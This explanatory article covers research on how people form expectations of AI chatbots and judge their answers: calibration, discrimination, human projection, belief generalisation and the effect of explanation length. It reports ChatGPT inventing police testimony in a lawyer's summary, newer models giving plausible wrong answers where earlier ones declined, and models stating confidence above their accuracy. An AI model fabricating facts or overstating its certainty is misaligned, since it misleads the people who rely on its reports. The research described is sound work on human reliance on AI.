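# What people expect of AI chatbots and what the chatbots deliver in factual and creative tasks

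## What the gap is and how it is measured

A chatbot answers typed or spoken requests in conversation using a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Some chatbots also search the web before they answer. People use them to look up facts, summarise documents, draft letters and write stories, and each time they make a guess about how good the answer will be, which can be too high or too low. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction study the gap between what people expect and what they get, both in factual tasks, such as naming the year of an event, and in creative ones, such as writing a story.

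A murder appeal in New Mexico shows how large the gap can be between what people expect of a chatbot and what it delivers. A defence lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave OpenAI's ChatGPT a computer-generated trial transcript and other case materials, presuming that it would produce "a bulletproof summary". The brief he filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports that the testimony apparently even included statements that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt, the sort of detail that real witnesses mention. In September 2026 the state's supreme court held Aarons in contempt and fined him $5,000 for failing to verify the filing. Aarons called it an honest mistake and said he had not understood how far AI could "hallucinate", the usual word for presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact.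 The justices found that hard to believe, since courts had already sanctioned dozens of lawyers over invented citations and misquoted law. But knowing that chatbots make mistakes isn't enough to judge how likely a particular summary is to contain one.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot generates its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In a first phase of training, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it assigns a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the result is an approximation of how language tends to continue from the preceding text, rather than a store of ready-made replies. When a user types a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, a selection rule picks one,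 the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The rule may always pick the most likely token or may choose partly at random, in which case the same question can get different answers.

Most chatbots run on models that developers have fine-tuned, first on examples of requests with good responses and then on the preferences of human raters. This makes answers more useful and produces much of the familiar assistant manner. Because the training targets the raters' judgement, a well-written answer may still be rated highly if the rater misses an error in it.

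The program does not check its sentence against the world at any point in the basic cycle. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment that asked participants in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The right answer is 2009, but the test chatbot sometimes answered 2000. A right and a wrong reply to that question can be identical except for the year. Practically all of the training text contains the patterns that make a sentence fluent, while a particular date may appear in only a few places, so a model can write very fluently and still be unreliable on dates. The prose gives readers little help in telling which answers are right. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concluded that users' confidence depends mainly on how an answer is presented: its language, density and style of communication.

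With web search, the product sends out a query and places the retrieved text in the model's input (the context) next to the user's question. The model then writes its answer token by token as before. Answering from documents or search results is called source-based answering, while answering from training alone is called closed-book answering. Lin cites a test on FreshQA, a set of factual questions, in which retrieved text raised the accuracy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by between 32.6% and 49.0% without any change to the model. But the retrieved page may be wrong, or the model may write something that the page doesn't support. Aarons, for example, got invented witnesses despite having supplied the case materials.

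### Expectation, reliance and performance

Three things went wrong together in the New Mexico case, and it helps to measure them separately. Aarons expected a flawless summary, he put it in a court filing without checking it, and the summary was false. An expectation is a belief about how likely the system is to do a task well. Reliance is behaviour: acting on the output. Performance is how well the system does in fact, and it belongs to a particular product in a particular configuration, since the same model may do much better with search switched on. (Even a plain error rate means little until one knows which answers it counts.)

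What people believe about a chatbot often matches how they use it, but not always. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Conversely, someone who thinks highly of a chatbot may check its work because the job requires it. Survey answers about trust therefore can't replace a record of what people did.

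Expectations can also change when performance does not. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT and Claude models, in versions dated January 2024 to August 2025. Each participant first saw a page describing either that model or a stronger or weaker one from the same family. Before using the model, people who had read an inflated description rated its intelligence at 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.79 among those who had read a deflated one. After three tasks, the difference was smaller but had not disappeared. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's actual strength, regardless of the description.

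Reliance can fail to match performance in two ways. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance from earlier work: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A user can get most answers right without having this ability. If a system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and its user accepts every answer, the user is 90% correct, which may be far better than working alone, but has still accepted all ten errors.

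Yazan and colleagues looked for both overreliance and underreliance in the same experiment. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions while seeing a chatbot's answer to each. The researchers made three of those answers right and three wrong, and participants were free to consult other sources. Some participants never saw a reason to question the chatbot, while others checked everything because they mistakenly assumed the questions were too hard for it. The researchers count this checking as underreliance, which stretches the word a little, since a person who checks a correct answer and then accepts it has lost only time. The experiment can show that both habits exist, but the researchers fixed the error rate at one half, so it can't show how much harm either habit does with a product that is right far more often.

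A 2024 medical trial suggests what could be lost when people rely too little on AI. According to Lin, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points above a control group on diagnostic reasoning, a difference that was not statistically significant, while GPT-4 alone beat the control group by 16 points. Much of what the model could offer never reached the physicians' final diagnoses, perhaps because they rejected good advice, or perhaps because they asked poor questions or used the tool at the wrong moment. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently before the AI combined their assessments. The doctors' accuracy was between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

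The simplest way to measure reliance is to count how often a person's final answer matches the system's, but as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, this count mixes people who followed the advice with people who would have given that answer anyway. One remedy is to have participants commit to an answer, show them the advice, and see whether they switch. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with more than one step. Other researchers measure only whether the person and the system together do better than the person alone. Employers often want to know this, but the measure can hide overreliance and underreliance that cancel out.

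### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers compare expectation with performance by asking people to estimate the probability that each answer is right, then checking the answers. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. A user who is 80% confident in each of 100 answers is well calibrated if about 80 of them are right.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, define it by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence:

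$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|conf(B_m) - acc(B_m)\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$. $conf(B_m)$ is the average confidence in that bin, and $acc(B_m)$ is the share of its answers that are right. The formula averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving more weight to bins with more answers.

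Suppose a user reads 100 answers, feels 90% sure of 60 of them and 60% sure of the other 40.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.14. Most of it comes from the answers the user felt surest about, which are also the ones the user is least likely to check.

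All of the error in this example is overconfidence, but this can't be seen from the ECE alone. Another user might be 90% sure of each of 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% sure of each of another 50, of which 35 are right. This user's average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, but the ECE is still 0.10 because the user trusts the first batch too much and the second too little. A study of overtrust therefore has to report the direction of the error as well as its size.

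Good calibration can be of little practical use. In the table, 64 of the 100 answers are right. A user who knew that figure and assigned 64% confidence to every answer would have an ECE of zero and no idea which 36 to check. What this user lacks is discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Its common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, named after a graph but easier to grasp as a game. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and see which of them had the higher confidence. The AUC is the share of such pairs in which the right answer wins, with a tie counted as half a win:

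$$AUC = \frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}T}{R \times F}$$

$R$ is the number of right answers and $F$ is the number of wrong ones, so there are $R \times F$ possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. $W$ is the number of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, and $T$ is the number in which the two confidences are tied. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues give has no term for ties, so it counts them as zero. Ties are common when there are only a few levels of confidence, and the usual convention is to count each tie as one half.

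An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the right answer in a pair has the higher confidence half the time. This holds however accurate the system is, because every pair contains one right answer and one wrong one. An AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and an AUC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

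The user in the table has 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which makes 2,304 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The user was more confident in the right answer in 756 pairs and equally confident in both answers in 1,152, which gives an AUC of 0.58, a weak signal. Checking only the 40 answers the user felt less certain about would catch 18 of the 36 errors, while checking 40 at random would catch about 14. Real readers seem to do about as well as this user. In the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues, with models from 2022 to 2024, people's AUC was about 0.6.

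Both measures work for any source of confidence, including the model. Steyvers and colleagues read the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see, and compared it with the confidence of people who saw only the text. A chatbot can also state its confidence in words or as a percentage, but a reader who adopts that confidence also adopts any error in it. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested commercially available models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, as people's does.

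### Factual and creative tasks

These calculations only work if someone can mark an answer right or wrong. That is usually possible for factual tasks, though the correct answer can change. For example, Yazan and colleagues used a question about which country has the most forest per person. The answer was Suriname during the experiment but later became Guyana.

A story has no single correct answer, so somebody has to judge it, and the score depends partly on who judges and what they are told to look for. The three tasks in the study by Morabito and colleagues differed in how clearly a correct answer was defined. In the first, participants tried to reproduce a target image. The second was an outreach message for a job application, with fixed requirements such as the name of the addressee, and the third was a set of funny acronyms, which had no correct answer. GPT-5 scored all of the submissions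 from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. On a sample that human raters also scored, it agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other. That is reasonable support for the method, but it also means that the scores are subject to the vagueness of human taste. One can still compute an ECE by asking a user how likely readers are to prefer a given poem, which would measure how well the user predicts those readers' preferences.

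The gap in creative work has two parts. The first is how the quality of a single piece compares with what its user expected, and the second is how much the pieces vary across users. A thousand people who ask a chatbot for the boiling point of water should all get the same answer, but a thousand people who ask for a short story should not all get the same plot, even if every version is good. A user who sees only one story can't tell how closely it resembles the others, so they may be right that it is good but wrong that it is unusual. Lin describes a study in which readers judged stories written with AI help to be more creative individually, but the stories were more similar to one another.

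Lin reports that in a dataset of more than four million artworks, the average novelty of work by people using AI declined, while the most novel work became more novel among creators who explored widely. Whether AI use reduced variety therefore depends on whether one measures the average or the most novel work. Lin also argues that bland output usually reflects product choices, such as cautious selection rules and uniform instructions to the model, and is not mathematically inevitable.

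Expectations of creative work can also be too low. The academic publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science tell authors that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creativity as something a system either has or lacks, and would instead ask how reliably a given system performs a specific creative task.

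## How people form expectations of a chatbot

People have expectations of a chatbot before it answers anything, and they revise them with each answer they see. Polls record the initial expectations, and experiments can show how people generalize from a few answers to all the questions they haven't asked yet.

### What people say they expect

Americans rate AI much higher at some kinds of work than at others. In November and December 2025, the polling firm YouGov asked 51,993 people aged 16 and over how well an AI tool could currently perform each of 14 workplace tasks. YouGov ran the survey for the AI developer Anthropic, which published the answers in *Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (2026). Research ranked highest, with 75% saying AI was as good as humans or better, and service and support ranked lowest, with 44%. The other 56% includes people who didn't know or skipped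 the question, as well as those who thought AI was worse than humans.

The poll can't show whether these expectations are right, because "research" covers both looking up a date and reviewing the literature on a disease, and a chatbot may be good at one and poor at the other. Respondents were more willing to involve AI in tasks they thought it did well, but even for research and data analysis, nearly half wanted no AI in their own work.

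In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put mostly the same questions to US adults and to Anthropic's own staff in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary of the study, gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff. One set of questions covered when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, as well as a skilled professional. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the future. Among the staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

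The public's agreement with the staff about the present is some evidence that the public isn't badly out of date, though both groups could be making the same mistake. The comparison also leaves out the least certain members of the public, because the analysis dropped "don't know" answers. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that option, depending on the question, and the staff didn't have it.

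The groups also reported different experiences. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of the staff. The kind of work they do may explain part of the difference. But if people base their expectations on what they have seen AI do for them, the two groups have formed theirs from quite different evidence.

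### From a few answers to a general belief

Pollsters ask people about whole categories of work, but someone deciding whether to give a chatbot a tax question has usually seen it answer a few other questions and has to guess from those how well it will handle this one. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) modeled this guess mathematically in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*

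Let $f$ be a language model and $x$ a question. The belief $b(x|f)$ is the probability that a person assigns to the model answering $x$ correctly. Once the person has seen the model's answer to another question, $x'$, the belief becomes $b(x|x',f)$. The human generalization function, as Vafa and colleagues call it, maps the observed answer to the new belief. For example, a person who has seen a model solve college physics problems may expect it to solve elementary mathematics problems, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

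These beliefs matter because people use them to decide which questions to hand over. In the simplest version, a person delegates every question for which the belief exceeds some threshold, say 90%. The result is a distribution $h(x|f)$, which gives the share of each question among all those that the model receives. If $t(x,f(x))$ is 1 when the model's answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the model's deployed performance is

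$$\sum_x h(x|f)\,t(x,f(x))$$

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its score is the same sum with fixed weights $p(x)$ in place of $h(x|f)$. A model that answers more questions correctly can only score higher on a benchmark, but it can score lower in deployment because people may send it different questions.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models that can both do arithmetic. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Suppose a user has 100 questions:

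| Type of question | Number | Weaker model gets right | Stronger model gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Single-variable calculus | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Multivariable calculus | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The weaker model would score 50% on a benchmark of all 100 questions, and the stronger one would score 75%. The user first tries out each model. The weaker one fails at calculus, so the user sends it only the arithmetic, and its deployed performance is 100%. The stronger one solves a multivariable problem, so the user concludes that it can do any mathematics and sends it all 100 questions, and its deployed performance is 75%.

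The stronger model still gives 25 more right answers, so whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm its 25 wrong answers do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the user was better off with the weaker model. A user who knew about the gap in the stronger model's abilities would ask it only the 75 questions it can answer correctly, so the whole loss comes from the user's false belief about what the model can do.

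Vafa and colleagues prove that this kind of reversal is possible for any two models where one can answer everything the other can, provided neither is always right or always wrong. The proof shows only that some way of choosing questions would reverse the order, so the researchers ran a survey to find out how people actually choose them.

Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law, and BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks chosen because they are difficult for language models. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 tasks.

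When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, has no bearing on whether a model can do arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of such cases, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and used more of those pairs in each new round. The dataset therefore shows how people generalise from one answer to another, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do so.

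The changes in belief were fairly predictable. On 492 new pairs, BERT's predictions had an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. A simple formula that used only whether the first answer was right reached 0.60. BERT predicted that people would change their beliefs with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The difficulty of the question seems to matter too. People will probably change their minds about a model's chemistry if it gets a basic question about colours wrong, but are unlikely to if it gets the question right.

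### Do stronger models mislead people more?

Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the real answers of eight models from 2023. They scored each belief $b$ with the formula

$$\ell_\alpha(y,b) = yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards confidence in right answers and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the doubt counts, so it is large for users who can't afford mistakes. A user with a given $\alpha$ delegates a question when the belief is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. This threshold is 50% when $\alpha$ is 1, and 99% when $\alpha$ is 99. After rescaling, the scores run from zero to one, and higher is better:

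| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scores best when mistakes matter little and worst when they matter a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude from this that larger models can give people false confidence, and that people may then use them for the wrong tasks.

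The reversal is slight, however. GPT-4 still leads at a threshold of 90%, and at 99% it trails Alpaca, a much weaker model, by only 0.013. At 99%, almost all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average chance people would give the model of getting those questions wrong. Scores of 0.38 and 0.39 mean that people would give both models a little over a 60% chance of getting them right. The calculation also uses BERT's predictions for 500 randomly sampled pairs of questions, rather than the choices of people who had spent time with GPT-4. The result is better evidence that people have trouble anticipating the errors of any of these models than that the strongest one misleads them most.

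Some of the errors were surprising. After participants saw Llama-2 correctly track one football player's position through a series of swaps, they became more confident that it could do the same for another player, but it couldn't. Llama-2 also solved an economics problem but failed at basic arithmetic. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures were.

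### Human projection

People reasonably think less of someone who gets an easy question wrong than of someone who gets a hard one wrong. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people judge ChatGPT the same way. They use the term "human projection" for the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for AI.

The researchers collected 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults recruited online who got it wrong. They also gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in which problems ChatGPT missed. It failed about one problem in five across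 the whole range of difficulty, including problems that nearly everybody solved.

In December 2023, 911 people each worked through ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each one correctly, with a small payment for accurate predictions. Their average estimate was 80%, almost exactly ChatGPT's actual accuracy. But they overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected about 65%. A person with these beliefs would spend most of their checking time on the hard problems, although the easy ones were just as likely to be wrong.

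A separate group of 222 people predicted the results of a randomly chosen human. Their predictions fell about twice as steeply with difficulty, from 85% to 30%. This could mean that people project human difficulty onto ChatGPT only in part. Dreyfuss and Raux allow for this in their model, in which the difficulty that a person ascribes to a task for the AI is

$$\tilde{\delta}^A = \lambda\,\delta^H + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^A$$

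Here $\delta^H$ is the task's difficulty for humans, $\delta^A$ is its true difficulty for the AI, and $\lambda$ is the degree of projection, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Another explanation is that people simply think computers are better at mathematics than humans. To check this, the researchers looked at the tenth of predictors who were most optimistic about other people. As tasks got harder, their predictions for other people fell about as gently as the predictions for ChatGPT, so at least part of the difference seems to come from a higher opinion of the machine.

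### What people learn from a success or a failure

Projection also affects what people conclude from each answer. Suppose that a solver is either strong or weak, with even odds, and that both kinds do worse on hard problems:

| What happens | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | New probability that the solver is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Fails an easy problem | 1% | 10% | 9% |
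| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 85% | 32% |

The last column uses Bayes' rule, dividing the chance for a strong solver by the sum of both chances. Solving an easy problem is weak evidence of ability, since almost everyone can do it, but failing one is strong evidence that the solver is weak. For hard problems, success is more informative than failure. This reasoning is sound for people but not for ChatGPT 3.5, which failed easy and hard problems about equally often, so failing an easy problem revealed no more about its ability than failing a hard one.

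Dreyfuss and Raux found that people still reason this way about ChatGPT. Participants estimated its chances of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved another problem, and gave a new estimate. After a success, the estimate rose by an extra 1.6 points for every 10 points of difficulty in the problem they had seen, a difference of about 13 points between the easy and hard problems in the experiment. After a failure, the estimate fell, and it fell further if the problem was easy, though the effect of difficulty was only about half as large. The researchers suggest that people may also compare the two problems directly. A failure on a hard problem may then seem more relevant to another hard problem, which would partly offset the effect of failing an easy one.

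Projection can also stop people from dividing work sensibly. Dreyfuss and Raux analyse a firm that has an easy and a hard task and can give each to a human or to an AI. Suppose the AI is better only at the hard one. A manager who fully projects sees it do well there, infers that it has more ability than a human, and therefore expects it to win at the easy task too. In their model such a manager never settles on using the AI for just one of the tasks, even where that would be most profitable, and ends up giving it everything or nothing. (In an experiment, a less humanlike presentation of the AI made full delegation rarer.)

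Human difficulty is sometimes more informative than it was for those 414 problems. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks including addition, anagrams and science questions. They found that the models generally failed more often on items that people find harder, a property they call difficulty concordance. But even the largest models had no range of questions easy enough to answer without errors. They were also more likely to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier models had avoided the question.

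In the tasks that Zhou and colleagues studied, someone who expects a chatbot to find the same tasks hard that people do would correctly expect more errors on long additions than on short ones. Their only mistake would be to assume that the short ones need no checking. With ChatGPT 3.5 and the school problems, thinking about difficulty would not help them predict errors. Users can't easily tell which of these situations they are in.

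### Odd errors and lost users

So far, most of the harm from false expectations has come from overtrust, but Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment in which people turned away from a chatbot that was mostly right. The chatbot, Dewey, answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData.org. It matches a user's question to the closest one in a stock of prepared questions and answers that the site's staff have checked, then displays the prepared answer instead of writing a new one. When it makes a mistake, it therefore typically gives a good answer to a different question.

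The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of such errors. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing in different words, and parents rated Dewey's two answers equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much easier to make sense of than the other. In one pair, the users wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. One got advice on where in the car to install the seat, and the other got a discussion of baby food brands.

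The participants were current or expecting parents. One group of 451 people saw the more understandable errors, and another group of 454 saw the odd ones. Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but those who saw the odd errors lowered their beliefs about its performance by 80% more and their trust by 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link either to the chatbot or to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 49% of those who had seen the understandable errors and 39% of those who had seen the odd ones. Later, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, but that was only about 15 people and 6 people.

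The researchers showed both groups only Dewey's errors, although parents rate a large majority of its answers as highly useful. The errors shown to the two groups were equally useless and came from the same system, so the ten-percentage-point difference reflects how the errors looked. This difference is the clearest sign in this research that people may reject a useful system for a poor reason.

Dreyfuss and Raux argue that Dewey measures similarity between texts differently from a human. The answers about baby food and installing the seat were each the best match by Dewey's measure, so the baby food answer doesn't suggest that Dewey fails more often. But the participants had no way of knowing this. Someone who asks an unfamiliar adviser about car seats and hears about baby food has fair grounds for looking elsewhere. The parents applied a rule that works well with people and drew a wrong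 conclusion about Dewey. The size of the effect may not carry over to most chatbots, because they write their own answers and make other kinds of errors, such as inventing details.

Projection may help explain why some experiments find that people prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a human, while others find that people drop an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that projection can lead to either result. An algorithm's success on a task people find hard makes them too optimistic about it, and its failure on a task they find easy makes them too pessimistic.

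### Does skill at one task predict skill at another?

The mathematics experiment covered a single subject, but a chatbot offers translation, legal advice and poetry in the same window. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) examines in controlled simulations how beliefs carry over between tasks. When users' belief in the AI's performance was 10 points higher at the end of one task, they began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, even if the two tasks were unrelated. The paper's interpretation is that users form one mental model of the AI instead of a separate expectation for each task. If so, users may trust a chatbot's facts too much because it writes fluently, and a single bad error can put them off features that work well.

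The survey by Vafa and colleagues found less change in people's beliefs, probably because it showed them only one answer to one question. For most random pairs of questions, many people seem to have thought this too little to justify a new estimate for the second question. Experience with a whole task gives a stronger impression. Dreyfuss and Raux add that people see some abilities as more closely related than others, which would explain why a right answer in mathematics raises expectations for physics but not for literature.

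*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) suggests that people are often right to expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at others. The study compares language models in 56 subjects and estimates each model's general ability. In subjects as different as nutrition, prehistory and moral disputes, the models ranked almost the same as they did by general ability. A smaller number of subjects departed from this pattern, some substantially.

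But a correlation between models can help people choose a chatbot, and is of limited help in deciding what to ask the one they already use. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in psychology, and 60%, 50% and 40% in law. Their order is the same in both subjects, so the correlation is perfect, and someone who wants a chatbot for legal questions could safely choose the one that is best at psychology. However, someone who has only seen how well that model does in psychology might assume that abilities go together and expect it to score 90% in law too, which is 30 points too high.

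Abilities may also group differently in language models than in people. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) finds that when tasks seem to need similar abilities in people, such as reasoning about a text and common-sense reasoning, a language model that does well at one doesn't necessarily do well at the other. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites the term "jagged technological frontier" for this unevenness. Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 after finding that GPT-4 did well at some tasks and poorly at others that looked much the same.

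### Expectations of newer models

The experiments on generalisation and projection date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and both people and models have changed since. Vafa and colleagues note that people may generalise differently as they come to understand language models better, and recommend repeating the survey over time. Morabito and colleagues, using models dated up to August 2025, found that first impressions still have some influence.

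The models have changed more. Dreyfuss and Raux say that their results for ChatGPT 3.5 don't describe the most advanced systems. Their participants predicted 90% accuracy on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. For a model that solves practically all school mathematics, both predictions would be too low, the second by about 35 points. With the same expectations, people who trusted ChatGPT 3.5 too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones would trust the newer model too little on both.

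Projection can also lead to overtrust as an AI improves. In Dreyfuss and Raux's analysis, people who project initially hold back for longer than the AI's performance justifies, because its failures at easy tasks make it look incompetent. Once they adopt it, they use it even for tasks that humans still do better. On this account, a person who refused to use a chatbot in 2023 might rely on it too much a few years later without having changed their way of thinking.

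Users also have fewer chances to learn where a chatbot fails when it is more accurate. If a chatbot gets 82% of its answers right and its errors occur at random, the chance of seeing no error in ten answers is about 14%, so most new users soon find out that it makes mistakes. At 98% accuracy, the chance is about 82%, so most people who try the chatbot ten times will see only right answers and have no evidence about where it fails.

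## How people judge whether an answer is right

Even a very accurate chatbot gets some answers wrong, so a user who wants to catch the errors has to judge each answer separately. People who know the subject can compare the answer with what they know, and others can look it up. Someone who does neither has to judge by how fluent, long and detailed the answer is, and how certain it sounds.

### What readers notice

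Many people believe they can recognise errors from the answer itself. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, and 58% of this group said they had recognised them by their poor content. But people can only report the hallucinations they noticed, and they are unlikely to notice a false date in a well-written paragraph. *Plausibility as Failure* found that evaluators were worse at recognising errors when answers were more fluent and plausible.

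People also judge how confident someone or something is without hearing or reading any words from them. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched another person and a robot pick which of two images contained a faint pattern, then rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The robot's average rating was 54 and the person's was 46, even though the researchers used the same rules to generate both sets of choices and response times. The result was similar when a person and an algorithm compared the populations of two countries.

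In another experiment, observers first saw one algorithm get 79% of its choices right and another get 54%. The researchers then made the two equally accurate, but observers still thought the one that had started out better was more confident. People's prior expectations of a system therefore affect how confident it seems, although they can find an adviser confident and still think it wrong.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

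Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' judgements with the model's internal probabilities to find out how much readers miss. Their two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, gave short answers to trivia questions.

The researchers gave the model each multiple-choice question with its four options and recorded the probabilities that the next token would be A, B, C or D. They then divided each probability by the sum of the four. If the probabilities are 0.36, 0.18, 0.12 and 0.06, their sum is 0.72. The model's answer is A, and its confidence is 0.36 divided by 0.72, or 50%.

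Trivia questions have no fixed answer options, so the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it the question with that answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They calculated the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. Every participant read 40 questions with these explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right, without seeing the model's own probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table gives the AUC (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones) and the ECE (how far confidence is from accuracy).

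| Model | AUC, model | AUC, readers | ECE, model | ECE, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.104 | 0.264 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.154 | 0.291 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.141 | 0.165 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in AUC the discrimination gap and the difference in ECE the calibration gap. Across the three models, readers' advantage over guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones was 33% to 41% of the model's. The model's probabilities therefore contain a good deal of information about which answers are wrong, but most of it doesn't reach the reader.

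The discrimination gap is large for all three models, but the calibration gap almost disappears for GPT-4o mini. One likely reason is that GPT-4o mini answered 63% of its questions correctly, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM 2. With the two older models, readers erred mostly by being overconfident, and high confidence is less of a mistake when the model is more accurate.

Readers would probably have overestimated the models less if the researchers had used an ordinary mix of questions. The researchers wanted every level of model confidence to be about equally common, so they included many questions on which the model had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment.

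### Length and detail

In the second experiment, 179 new participants read explanations in nine versions, combining three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest versions, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

The longer the explanation, the more confident readers were that the answer was right. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version. Detail can be a reasonable sign that a person knows a subject, because someone who doesn't will usually struggle to write a hundred specific words about it. A language model can write them just as easily for a wrong answer. In this experiment, the researchers gave the model its answer and told it to write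 an explanation, whether or not the answer was right.

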